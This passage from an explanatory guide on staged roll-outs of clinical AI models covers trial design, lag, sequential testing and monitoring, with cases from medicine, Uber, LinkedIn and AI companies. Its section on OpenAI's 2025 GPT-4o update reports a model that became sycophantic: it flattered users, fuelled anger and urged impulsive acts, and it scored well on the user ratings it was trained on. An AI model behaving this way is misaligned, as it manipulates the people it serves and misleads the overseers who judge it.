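The other trial's result was much less welcome. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, randomised 205 general practices in Britain. Doctors at 96 of them received a stethoscope with software that checks for heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and valve disease. The other 109 practices carried on as before. Over 12 months, the trial found no clear difference in new heart-failure diagnoses. The rate in practices with the device was 0.94 times the rate in the others (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02).

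The doctors rarely used the device. They recorded 12,725 examinations in practices with 701,933 registered patients, so it reached fewer than 2% of them. In *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, an article for Imperial College London, Medcalf reports that use declined in some practices because the device added steps and fitted badly with their record systems.

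Medcalf also reports that doctors found nearly twice as many new cases of heart failure among patients they examined with the device as among those they did not. This comparison is much weaker evidence, because the patients examined with the device were not chosen at random. Doctors use a stethoscope when they suspect a heart problem, so these patients would probably have had more diagnoses even with an ordinary stethoscope. StatsChat (2026), a New Zealand site about statistics in the news, points out that the device has to do better than a stethoscope and a doctor's own intelligence. The comparison between practices includes all the doctors who had the device but did not use it, and an organisation that buys it for everyone will have such doctors too.

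### What the stages can reveal

A roll-out produces some evidence of spillover even without a special design, because each stage changes the share of cases on the new model. If the hospitals still on the old score get steadily worse as others switch, and the season doesn't explain the change, the new score is probably affecting them. *Modeling Interference Using Experiment Roll-out* (Boyarsky, Namkoong and Pouget-Abadie, 2023) builds a method on this observation.

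Analysts start with several candidate models of who affects whom. For the hospital group, hospitals might affect only their neighbours in one model and all those that use the same ambulance service in another, while a third has no spillover. Analysts leave out one stage, fit each candidate to the remaining stages and predict the results of the missing one. They repeat this for every stage and choose the candidate with the smallest average error.

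Boyarsky and colleagues tested the method on a simulated marketplace where they knew the right answer. The method chose the wrong candidate in 12.6% of runs when exposure rose in five equal steps to 50%, and in 81.2% when they took as many measurements but kept exposure at 50% throughout. The changes in exposure therefore helped distinguish the candidates more than the amount of data did. All the methods they compared did worse when units differed from one another and conditions changed over time, as they do in hospitals.

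The method also has a limit that more data can't remove. Boyarsky and colleagues point out that if a roll-out stops at 50% and spillover begins at 51%, the trial provides no data on the spillover. The scan backlog has this problem, with the threshold at 83%.

*Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge* (Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu, 2022) shows how to estimate the total effect without knowing who affects whom. If F(x) is the average outcome when a random share x of people have the new model, the total effect is F(1) − F(0). In the early stages, a team can measure F only at small values of x, so it has to extrapolate to F(1). Cortez and colleagues assume that each person's outcome depends only on combinations of at most β people who have the new model. F is then a polynomial of degree β or less, which can be determined by measuring it at β +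 1 values of x, such as two for a straight line or three for a curve with one bend.

Extending a curve a long way magnifies small errors enormously. With β = 2 and measurements at 0%, 5% and 10% exposure, the formula is:

F(1) − F(0) = 170 × F(0) − 360 × F(0.05) + 190 × F(0.10)

If chance raises measured mortality at 5% exposure from 4.00% to 4.01%, the estimated effect is wrong by 3.6 percentage points, almost the whole death rate. With measurements at 0%, 25% and 50%, the weights are 2, −8 and 6, so the same error at 25% shifts the estimate by only 0.08 points. In general, the variance, a measure of how widely the estimate scatters, grows in proportion to (β/p)^(2β), where p is the highest share reached. For β = 2, this factor is 160,000 when p is 10% and 256 when p is 50%. Forecasts from the early stages of a roll-out are therefore very unreliable, even though that is when they would be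 most useful.

The same three researchers propose a partial remedy in Cortez-Rodriguez, Eichhorn and Yu (2024), *Combining Rollout Designs and Clustering for Causal Inference under Low-order Interference*. Instead of putting 10% of patients everywhere on the new score, the group could pick a fifth of its hospitals and go up to 50% there. The same number of patients are exposed, but the curve doesn't have to be extrapolated nearly as far. This introduces some bias because the chosen hospitals still exchange patients with the others. The group can reduce the bias by choosing hospitals that exchange patients mostly with one another. But such hospitals tend to resemble each other, perhaps because they all serve the same wealthy city, which makes their results less informative about the rest.

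A low-degree polynomial generally can't represent a threshold either. The scan backlog is zero at 5%, 10% and 80% exposure, so a curve through those points predicts zero at 100%. But the number of scans doctors order rises steadily, from 153 a day at 5% exposure to 156 at 10%, and a straight line through those points reaches 210 at full exposure, ten more than the service can read. The group should therefore extrapolate the demand on each shared service and compare it with capacity. The increase is easier to measure at the exposed hospitals, where 1.5 extra scans on top of 3.75 is a rise of 40%, than in the total for all 40 hospitals, where three extra scans on top of 150 is a rise of 2%.

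### The first hospital

A hospital with spare intensive-care beds, an experienced emergency team and managers who want the new score is a safer place to start, because fewer patients will come to harm there if the score has a fault that the shadow run missed. But the spare beds also hide the shortage that the group most needs to know about, and the experienced team may rescue patients whom the score has missed.

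Published research has a similar bias. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* notes that most large studies reporting better outcomes from AI early-warning systems took place in hospitals that were well resourced or had established rapid-response teams, which rush to patients who suddenly get worse. The study covers three Korean hospitals that could not afford such a team. It also discusses a randomised trial in which staff saw the risk scores but had no set procedure for responding, and patients did no better. A good result from a hospital with a strong team may therefore depend on the team as much as on the score.

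The group can start at a hospital where mistakes would do less harm, look only for faults there, and leave that hospital out of any estimate of benefit. For the comparison that follows, it can pair the eight regions by how full their intensive-care beds usually are, then toss a coin in each pair to decide which region gets the new score first. This ensures that some crowded hospitals get the score early, and it prevents the keenest managers from volunteering to go first and making the score look better than it is. The crowded hospitals may need an extra senior doctor on duty for the first few weeks. The group should count only their results from after that doctor has left, unless it intends to pay for one at all 40 hospitals.

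## Setting the size and length of each stage

Once the hospital group has chosen where to start, it has to decide how many hospitals each stage covers and how long to wait before adding more. Suppose it plans four stages, with 1, 4, 10 and then all 40 hospitals using the new score. At 50 admissions a day per hospital, those stages expose 50, 200, 500 and 2,000 patients a day.

The simplest way to set the length of a stage is to count cases. If a harm does not occur in 3,000 cases, then by the rule of three we can be 95% confident that it affects fewer than 1 patient in 1,000. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 cases without the harm.

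| Hospitals on the new score (invented example) | Admissions a day | Days to rule out 1 in 1,000 | Days to rule out 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 60 | 600 |
| 4 | 200 | 15 | 150 |
| 10 | 500 | 6 | 60 |
| 40 | 2,000 | 1.5 | 15 |

A trial at a single hospital is therefore best used to find common faults, because it would take nearly two years to learn anything there about a 1-in-10,000 harm. The table's figures also depend on staff seeing each harm immediately and recognising that the new score caused it. The harm from attaching one patient's score to another patient's record might meet both conditions, but most harms don't.

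### Harms that also happen without the new score

If 4% of the invented group's patients die under the old score, about 120 of any 3,000 will die whichever score the group uses, and nothing in their records says which deaths the new score caused. The group has to compare death rates on the two scores. The usual formula for the number of patients needed on each is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

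Here p₁ and p₂ are the death rates on the old and new scores. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. With ten hospitals on each score, the group would need the following times.

| Death rate on the new score, against 4.0% on the old (invented example) | Patients needed on each score | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0% | 6,700 | 13 |
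| 4.5% | 25,500 | 51 |
| 4.1% | 610,000 | 1,220 |

The last row shows the same harm of 1 in 1,000 as before. Detecting it now takes about 200 times as many patients on each score, which is too many for any stage of a reasonable length.

These figures are still too low, because patients in the same hospital share doctors, beds and local habits, so each one adds less information than an independent patient would. To correct for this, statisticians multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)c, where m is the number of patients per hospital and c measures how alike patients in the same hospital are. If c is 0.001, hospitals' underlying death rates here typically lie about 0.6 percentage points from the average, and the 13 days in the first row become 41. The trial in the second row becomes impossible, because ten hospitals can never provide more information than 10,000 independent patients would (10 ÷ 0.001),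 however long the stage lasts. Adding hospitals, or comparing each hospital with its own past, would help more than lengthening the stage.

### Why lag matters most

Now take a harm that staff can recognise, but only after a delay. Suppose the new score causes r such harms a day, each becomes visible after a lag of L days, and the group acts once it has seen k of them. The new score causes the kth harm on day k/r, and somebody sees it on day k/r + L. By then the total is:

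r × (k/r + L) = k + rL

The table below uses a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, a lag of 30 days and a group that acts after five harms.

| Hospitals on the new score (invented example) | Harms a day | Days until the fifth is visible | Patients harmed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 130 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 55 | 11 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 40 | 20 |
| 40 | 2 | 32.5 | 65 |

Exposing all 40 hospitals lets the group find the problem soonest, but it harms about six times as many patients as exposing four. When the group acts, staff can see harm in five patients. Harm to another 60 will appear over the following month, and rolling back can't help those patients.

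If the lag were zero, the total would be five at every stage size. In this formula, a small stage reduces harm only because of the lag, so L should include every delay between the harm and the roll-back. If nurses notice a harm after two days but a committee discusses it only at monthly meetings, the lag can be 32 days.

The formula also leads to a rule about length. At the end of a stage of D days, the group knows the outcomes only of patients admitted in the first D − L days. If the stage is shorter than the lag, it knows none of them, and the stage has revealed nothing about that harm. A stage therefore has to outlast the lag of the harms it is meant to catch. To learn the outcomes of N patients at a admissions a day, it must last:

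D = L + N/a

If the group ignores this and spends one week at each of the first three stages, all 40 hospitals have the new score after 21 days. No harm appears in those three weeks, because each takes 30 days to show. The fifth harm becomes visible around day 50, by which time the score has harmed about 64 patients, compared with 65 if the group had switched every hospital on the first day.

The schedule below follows the rule. Its third column includes patients from earlier stages.

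| Hospitals (invented example) | Length of stage | Patients whose 30-day outcome is known at the end | Harm rate ruled out if all are unharmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 days | 500 | 1 in 170 |
| 4 | 45 days | 5,000 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 10 | 36 days | 14,000 | 1 in 4,700 |
| 40 | First 31 days | 31,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

With this schedule, a harm of 1 in 1,000 would on average reach its fifth visible case on day 85, just as the four-hospital stage ends, after harming 11 patients instead of 64. The last row is also a stage, and the group should keep the old score ready throughout it. Some lags, such as that of the training records, are longer than any practical stage and require a holdback group that continues after the roll-out ends.

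### Eight volunteers in about an hour

The worst known case of a stage shorter than its lag comes from a drug trial. On 13 March 2006, at a research unit in a London hospital, six healthy men became the first people to receive TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates the immune system. Two others received a placebo. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry et al., 2006) reports that the infusions began at 8 a.m. and were given ten minutes apart. In the six men who received the drug, severe headaches began 50 to 90 minutes after infusion. With one infusion every ten minutes and a lag of about an hour, k + rL is 1 + 6, so about seven of the eight volunteers had started their infusions before the first could react.

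Within 12 to 16 hours, all six men who had received the drug were critically ill, with failing lungs and kidneys. All survived, though two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days. The trial had a second lag. Its protocol required blood samples to go to an outside laboratory, so the doctors didn't have the results while the men were getting worse.

The trial staggered the doses, but the volunteers' information sheet said this was "for practical reasons", according to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007). Neither the regulator's medical assessor nor the ethics committee questioned the intervals. A two-hour gap would have been long enough to see the first headache, but perhaps not to understand what it meant, since one man seemed to recover before his lungs failed. With a gap of a day, probably only one man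 would have become critically ill. No interval would have protected that first man, because the dose itself was too high.

An expert group appointed by the British government and led by Gordon Duff recommended giving the first dose of such drugs to one person only and leaving enough time for reactions before treating anyone else (CORDIS, *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*). The group kept sequential dosing among the recommendations in its final report (PharmaTimes, *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials*). The trial led the European Medicines Agency to issue a guideline in 2007, which it revised after a volunteer died in another first trial, in Rennes in 2016 (*Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development*). The new version covers criteria for stopping a study, continuous review of safety data, and rules for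 moving to the next dose (European Medicines Agency, *Revised guideline on first-in-human clinical trials*, 2017).

The Royal Statistical Society's recommendations are the easiest to apply to a model. The Society wanted every protocol to justify the interval between one person and the next, and to state how long safety results take to come back from the laboratory. The hospital group can do the same by writing the expected delay beside each harm on its list and checking that the stage lasts longer than each delay.

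### Looking at the results every day

A group running a 45-day stage will, and should, look at the deaths before day 45, but each look is another chance to be misled. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate keeps that rate only if the group uses it once. If the group tested five separate batches of patients, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. Repeated looks at accumulating data overlap, so the chance rises more slowly, to about 14% after five evenly spaced looks and 25% after 20. With 20 looks, a score that made no difference would therefore have one chance in four of appearing better or worse at some point. Both mistakes matter, because an impatient group may expand the roll-out on the first good day or panic on the first bad one.

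Sequential tests are designed for checking results repeatedly as data come in. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes one for releasing new features at Uber. At each check, the software calculates how likely the data would be if there were a real difference, averaged over a range of possible sizes, and divides this by how likely they would be if there were no difference. It raises an alarm if the ratio reaches 20.

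The threshold of 20 keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5%, even if somebody checks the ratio every hour. When there is no difference between the two versions, the ratio behaves like the money of a gambler who starts a fair game with £1 and can't borrow. His chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 1 in 20, however long he plays, because a higher chance would make the game profitable on average.

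The price is a wider margin of error. An ordinary 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. The sequential interval extends:

√[V(V + τ)/τ × (−2 ln α − ln(V/(V + τ)))]

V is the variance of the measured difference (the standard error squared), α is 0.05, and τ reflects the size of difference that the analysts expect. With the best possible τ, the sequential margin is about three standard errors. If ten of the group's hospitals used each score for 14 days, the ordinary margin would be 0.65 percentage points of mortality and the sequential one about 1.0, before allowing for differences between hospitals. The group has to decide before the trial whether checking the results daily is worth the wider margin, and for deaths it probably is.

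Another problem is that a test gives too many false alarms if it treats repeated observations of the same person as independent, such as one Uber customer's many sessions in a week. Zhao and colleagues checked a week of data every hour, 168 times in all, when nothing had changed. The uncorrected test's false-alarm rate exceeded its 5% limit, while three versions that allowed for returning users stayed below it. The hospital group would need a similar correction for patients who share a hospital.

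None of this applies to a harm whose cause is obvious. If the model gives an 80-year-old man the risk score of a newborn, an engineer shouldn't wait for the ratio to reach 20 before acting.

### How Uber and LinkedIn raise exposure

Uber's example schedule exposes 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and then 100% of users, with a day at each stage. Until the last stage, a group of the same size stays on the old version for comparison. A stage may raise no alarm only because too few people have used the feature, so Zhao and colleagues compared three rules for moving on. The first follows a fixed timetable. The second calculates how many users the test needs to detect a change of a chosen size, and exposes no more than that. The third sets a limit on the total loss, such as 1,000 lost trips, and picks the largest next stage that keeps the chance of exceeding that limit below a threshold such as 10%.

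They tried the rules on a week of real data, 200 times with no change and 200 times with an artificial change averaging 5%.

| Rule at Uber | Hours to detect the change | Hours to release a harmless feature | Share of runs with a change that exceeded the loss limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timetable, slower | 58 | 67 | 12% |
| Fixed timetable, faster | 52 | 63 | 22% |
| Number of users needed | 54 | 60 | 14% |
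| Limit on total loss | 44 | 52 | 12% |

The third rule was fastest in both directions, but the differences are modest and depend on the settings. Zhao and colleagues recommend starting with a fixed timetable, which is easy to understand and safe enough for most business purposes. That is good advice for a hospital too, provided the timetable is based on how long harms take to appear. The loss-limit rule could be dangerous there. Uber's figures arrive hourly, but if a hospital entered 30 days without apparent harm into the same formula, it would be counting patients whose harms had not yet had time to appear, and the formula would give a large next stage.

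Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, set one harm budget for the whole release, so losses at one stage reduce the losses allowed later. They also divide the permitted chance of exceeding the budget among the stages. If the group accepts a 10% chance over four stages, each stage can have 2.6%, since 0.974⁴ is about 0.90. Their calculation assumes no spillover, so it would not count the harm to a patient who loses a bed to somebody assessed with the new score.

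The group can work out a rougher budget by hand from the lag formula. If it will accept at most B harmed patients, then k + rL must not exceed B, so r can be at most (B − k)/L. With a budget of 20, a trigger of five and a lag of 30 days, r can be at most 0.5 harmed patients a day. If the model harms 1 in 1,000 patients, that limit is reached at 500 patients a day, or ten hospitals, so the group should expose no more than that until it has ruled out a harm rate of 1 in 1,000.

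At LinkedIn, the professional network, the complaint was that releases were too slow. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, report that the average experiment went through four stages of about six days each. Teams waited six days at 5% exposure and 6.5 days at 50%, although the two stages have different purposes. The letters SQR stand for speed, quality and risk, and the framework gives each phase one job:

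1. Small stages look for damage, and teams leave them as soon as the risk appears tolerable.
2. A stage at 50% measures the effect and lasts at least a week, so that it includes every day of the week.
3. Where engineers worry about capacity, brief stages above 50% check that the servers can cope.
4. Occasionally, a small share of users stays on the old version for a month or more, to show whether the effect lasts.

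The 50% stage is useful because it makes the comparison between versions more precise. If a share q of users has the new version, the variance of the comparison is proportional to 1/[q(1 − q)], which is 21 at 5% and 4 at 50%. One day at 50% therefore gives about as much precision as five days at 5%. The invented schedule skips this stage by jumping from 10 hospitals to 40. A stage with 20 hospitals on each score would give the group its most precise comparison, and another pause before 40 would test shared services such as scan reading. Using only full weeks, as LinkedIn insists, would also lengthen the first three stages slightly, to six, seven and six weeks.

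Other parts of the framework don't transfer. Xu and colleagues found that running an experiment for longer than a week added little precision, presumably because many of the same users came back. A hospital admits mostly new patients every week, so a longer trial there keeps adding precision. They also argue that a small stage can cost more than a big one if it runs longer. A change that loses 1% of revenue does more damage in two weeks at 10% exposure than in two days at 50%, and only the second stage is large enough to detect the loss. This argument holds only when the loss shows up at once, because a two-day stage can't detect a loss that takes 30 days to appear.

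LinkedIn's error limits suit a company that can find and reverse a bad change quickly. In the early stages, its software accepts up to a 20% chance of expanding a change that exceeds the company's risk limit, but only a 1% chance of wrongly blocking a tolerable one. If the test is still undecided after seven days, the software recommends expanding. When Xu and colleagues replayed 484 past experiments, 71% reached the 50% stage, in a median of 12 days, about half the time they had originally taken. At 5% exposure, the software approved 58% after one day, and six more days of data reversed none of those approvals. The method is therefore fast and consistent, at least for effects that appear within a week. A hospital where effects take 30 days to appear should swap the two error limits and wait when the test is undecided.

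### What waiting costs

Waiting also harms patients if the new score is better. Suppose it prevents one death per 1,000 admissions. Withholding it from 36 hospitals for 30 days would affect 54,000 patients (36 × 50 × 30) and lead to 54 preventable deaths. On the same assumption, the delay over the first three stages of the schedule above, 121 days in all, would lead to 213 preventable deaths.

This is a serious objection, and calling the slow option "safe" doesn't answer it. Deaths from a slow roll-out are as real as deaths from a faulty score, even though nobody will be able to name the patients. If the group knew the score worked, it should switch every hospital immediately.

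It doesn't know, so it has to weigh two expected losses. Another stage is worth its delay if:

p × d × h × T > q × b × W

On the left, p is the chance that the score has a serious fault, d is the chance that the extra stage would reveal it, h is the number of deaths the fault would cause each day at the hospitals still waiting, and T is the number of days it would go unnoticed after expansion. On the right, q is the chance that the score saves lives, b is the number it would save each day at those hospitals, and W is the length of the wait.

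Suppose the fault would kill ten patients per 1,000, and reviewers could trace these deaths to the score. At 36 hospitals, h is 18 and b is 1.8. Let T and W both be 30 days and d be 80%.

| What the group believes (invented example) | Lives that waiting is expected to save | Lives that waiting is expected to cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of the fault, 30% chance of the benefit | 43 | 16 | Wait |
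| 2% chance of the fault, 60% chance of the benefit | 9 | 32 | Expand |

A group might start in the first row and reach the second after a clean stage at four hospitals. The probabilities are judgements, and people may choose them to get the answer they want, so it helps to write them down before the stage begins. But it is hard to avoid comparing the harms of the two kinds of error, because any error limits imply such a comparison. In *Balancing Velocity and Confidence in Experimentation*, a post on the engineering blog of the delivery company DoorDash, Sajin (2022) points out that the usual limits treat launching a useless change as four times as bad as missing a good one. LinkedIn's early stages lean the other way, by 20 to 1, and neither company chose its ratio for decisions that could lead to deaths.

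The most useful term in the inequality may be d. If a stage can't reveal the fault, d is zero, and waiting causes deaths without preventing any. A stage of four hospitals is too small to detect a rise in mortality from 4.0% to 4.1%, so the group has no reason to delay the other 36 while it looks for such a rise.

The group can also shorten the wait by using an earlier sign of the same harm. Suppose an unplanned move to intensive care within five days predicts most of the deaths that would appear within 30 days. With a lag of five days, the first three stages could take 15, 20 and 11 days, and each would still yield as many known outcomes among its own new patients as before (500, 3,000 and 3,000). The running total after the third stage would be 7,750 instead of 14,000, because shorter stages admit fewer patients. The group would reach full use after 46 days instead of 121, and if the score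 saves one life per 1,000 admissions, the delay would lead to 82 avoidable deaths instead of 213. These gains depend on how well the early sign predicts deaths, which the group can check in its stored records before the first hospital starts.

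## Watching for effects on dependents during the trial

Once the stages are scheduled, the hospital group has to decide what to measure during them. Each high-ranked dependent on its map needs at least one measure of its own, because one dependent's results can look good while another's get worse. For example, a ward may answer all its alerts promptly while patients in the emergency department wait longer for a bed.

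### Choosing the measures

A measure has to cover the place where the harm would appear. Occupancy is a poor measure for intensive-care beds, because a unit that is always full stays at 100% however long the queue grows. The group should count the patients across a whole region, on either score, who waited more than, say, four hours for a bed.

When an outcome is slow to appear, the trial needs an early proxy for it. Unplanned moves to intensive care, for example, could stand in for 30-day deaths. But the new score can change how well those moves predict deaths. Staff may move flagged patients sooner as a precaution, which raises the number of moves even though no more patients die. They may also trust a low score and leave a sick patient on the ward, so that moves fall while deaths rise. The second case is more dangerous because the fall in moves looks like an improvement. The group can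 add a measure that doesn't depend on staff decisions, such as cardiac arrests on the ward, and check its proxies against the real outcomes as they arrive. By the end of the 45-day stage with four hospitals, it will know the 30-day outcomes of 5,000 patients. About 200 of them will have died, which is enough for a rough check on whether the proxy still predicts deaths as well as it did under the old score.

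Workload measures can give earlier warning than outcomes, but waiting times respond late. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, the average wait is u/(1 − u) times the length of one job, where u is the share of capacity in use. The table applies this formula to the hypothetical scan-reading service, which can read 200 scans a day.

| Share of hospitals on the new score (invented example) | Scans ordered a day | Capacity in use | Average wait, in multiples of one job |
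|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 150 | 75% | 3 |
| 10% | 156 | 78% | 3.5 |
| 50% | 180 | 90% | 9 |
| 67% | 190 | 95% | 19 |

At 10% exposure, the longer wait would be hard to tell apart from ordinary variation, so the group should track how much of each shared service's capacity is in use, as well as the queue. For nurses, it can track alerts per shift and the share they answer within 15 minutes.

Averages can hide harm to a subgroup. Suppose 5% of patients have kidney disease, and their death rate rises from 8% to 12% under the new score, while everyone else's falls by 0.2 percentage points. Overall mortality rises by only 0.01 points (0.05 × 4 − 0.95 × 0.2). By the formula in the previous section, the trial needs about 880 kidney patients on each score to detect the increase in their death rate. Ten hospitals admit that many in 35 days, though the outcomes take another 30 days to arrive, and similarities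 among patients at the same hospital would raise the number needed. Checking every subgroup would produce false alarms, as repeated looks at the data do, so it is better to name three or four in advance, starting with any suggested by the negative flips in the shadow run.

If a dependent is an AI agent, the group also has to record how the agent reached its output. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) argues that many failures are visible only in an agent's trajectory, the recorded sequence of its reasoning, tool calls and their results. The invented agent that writes handover notes could look up the wrong patient's score and still produce a note that reads well.

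### An update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and started withdrawing it four days later. The update had made the model sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

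OpenAI trains such a model partly by rewarding some replies more than others, based on several signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's offline tests of the update, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who received the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before release. Some of these testers were concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk before and had researchers working on related problems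 such as emotional reliance, but none of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy. It had to choose between the users' approval and the testers' unease. It launched the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

The roll-out began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night, engineers tried to reduce the harm quickly by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday they began a full roll-back, which they spread over about 24 hours to keep the service stable. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

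A staged trial detects only what it measures. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The update had been trained partly on the same kind of ratings, so a model that had learned to please people was likely to do well in the tests. Testing ten times as many users with the same measures would have given a more precise estimate of how much users liked the flattery. A longer test might have helped more. OpenAI said in its first statement that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

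It is less clear how much weight the testers' unease deserved. OpenAI does not report how often testers felt the same way about updates that proved harmless, and a company that stopped for every vague doubt would release very little. But engineers can turn a doubt into a test. They could have given the old and new versions a few hundred messages in which a user describes a bad plan, then counted how often each version endorsed it, which would have taken far less time than the repair.

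OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems of behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also said it would:

- give more weight to hands-on testing
- improve its offline tests, its A/B tests and its checks against its own written principles for the model
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before release
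- announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

These are the company's own commitments, and the account contains no evidence of how well they worked. The hospital group could make a similar mistake with a staff survey, because nurses may rate a score highly if it seldom interrupts them.

### Faults that averages hide

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how three overlapping faults in the software that runs its Claude models made some replies worse in August and September 2025. The company's usual checks on changes, which include benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and canaries, did not reveal what users were noticing.

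| Fault at Anthropic | When | Known exposure |
|---|---|---|
| The system sent some requests to servers set up for very long texts | From 5 August; engineers released a fix on 4 September and finished installing it on 18 September | 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model at first, and 16% in the worst hour |
| Replies contained words that didn't belong, such as Thai in an English answer | 25 August to 2 September | Some requests to Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4; no share given |
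| The program sometimes discarded the most likely next word | From late August; rolled back on 4 September for one model and 12 September for another | Confirmed for Haiku 3.5, and possible for some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

The first fault affected few requests until 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic distributes work among its servers unintentionally sent more requests to the wrong ones. Exposure can therefore grow without anybody deciding to start a new stage. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have the next one sent there too, so some people had bad service while others saw nothing unusual. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one request misrouted.

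Engineers exposed the third fault in August 2025 by removing a workaround they had added in December 2024 for a related error. They believed they had fixed the cause of that error, but the workaround had been hiding a deeper fault.

Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay in finding the faults. Its tests were noisy, and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the final answer may still be right. Even a serious fault has little effect on an average when it affects few requests. If the 0.8% of requests that were misrouted had failed 20 percentage points more often (an invented figure), the overall failure rate would have risen by only 0.16 points. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to users' conversations, particularly those that users had not reported.

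The first complaints from users, in early August, were hard to distinguish from the usual ones. By late August they were so frequent and persistent that Anthropic started to investigate. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect the increase with that day's change to the servers. Later reports also helped staff discover that the third fault might be affecting Opus 3. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests. It also said it would run quality tests continuously on its live systems and build tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy.

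The hospital group can make complaints easier to use by setting up one telephone number and a short form that automatically records the time, the ward and the version of the score. It also needs a single log of every change to its systems, including routine server changes, so that somebody can compare a rise in complaints with that day's changes. Ambulance crews, nursing homes and hospitals still on the old score should be able to use the number and form too, since a cascade may affect them first. Many people who complain won't know that the score is connected to their problem, so the form should just ask what went wrong.

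### Separating the model's effect from other changes

Patients may do worse during a trial because of influenza, a shortage of nurses or a new laboratory machine. Most of these changes affect a holdback group too. In the invented example below, patients do worse in winter than in autumn in both the regions on the new score and the holdback regions.

| Mortality (invented example) | Before the trial | During the trial | Change |
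|---|---|---|---|
| Regions on the new score | 4.0% | 4.5% | +0.5 points |
| Holdback regions | 4.2% | 4.9% | +0.7 points |

The group would blame the new score for the 0.5-point rise in mortality if it had no holdback regions. Using those regions, it can estimate that mortality would have risen by 0.7 points anyway, so the score appears to have reduced it by 0.2 points. Statisticians call this comparison of changes difference-in-differences. It assumes that mortality rates in the two sets of regions would have changed by the same amount without the new score, though they need not start at the same level. The group can't check this assumption directly, but it can check whether the rates moved together in earlier winters. It should also record any change that affects only one set of regions, such as an extra senior doctor.

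Spillover can spoil this comparison, as it can in a stepped-wedge trial, so the monitoring team should count patients who cross between the two sets of regions. A service that everyone shares, such as scan reading, has no holdback group. The team has to compare demand for it with a forecast based on previous years, or compare the scans that doctors order at hospitals with and without the new score.

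Keeping some hospitals on the old score after the wider roll-out lets the group look for slow effects, but patients there miss the benefit if the new score is better. Two hospitals admit 36,500 patients a year, so if the new score saves one life per 1,000 admissions, the holdback would lead to about 37 more deaths a year. The group should write down what it still needs to learn from those hospitals and set a date for ending the holdback.

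### A monitoring plan for the hospital group

The table below lists nine measures for the invented group. Each has one owner, because if two departments share a measure, each may assume the other is watching it.

| Dependent or source (invented example) | Measure | Threshold for an inquiry | Owner | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care bed allocation | Patients in the region, on either score, who wait over four hours for a bed | 17 in a week, where ten is normal | Regional bed manager | 1 day |
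| Transfers between hospitals | Patients who deteriorate within 24 hours of a transfer, from both hospitals' records | Twice the holdback regions' rate over two weeks | Head of transfers | 3 days |
| Ward alerts | Share that a nurse answers within 15 minutes | Below 85%, or ten points lower than in the first week | Ward's senior nurse | 1 day; weeks for a change of habit |
| Ward alerts | How long patients without an alert wait after pressing the call button | Two minutes longer than on holdback wards | Director of nursing | 1 week |
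| Sepsis model | Warnings a day | 15% above or below the shadow run's forecast | Engineer responsible for the model | 1 day |
| Training records | Share with the score, its version and what staff did | Below 98% | Head of records | 1 day |
| Nurse staffing | Shifts that are short of a nurse | 10% more than in holdback hospitals over a month | Staffing manager | 1 month |
| All patients | Deaths within 30 days, overall and for kidney patients | The limit set by the sequential test | Trial statistician | 30 days |
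| Complaints | Reports of similar problems | Three in a week | Patient-safety officer | Days |

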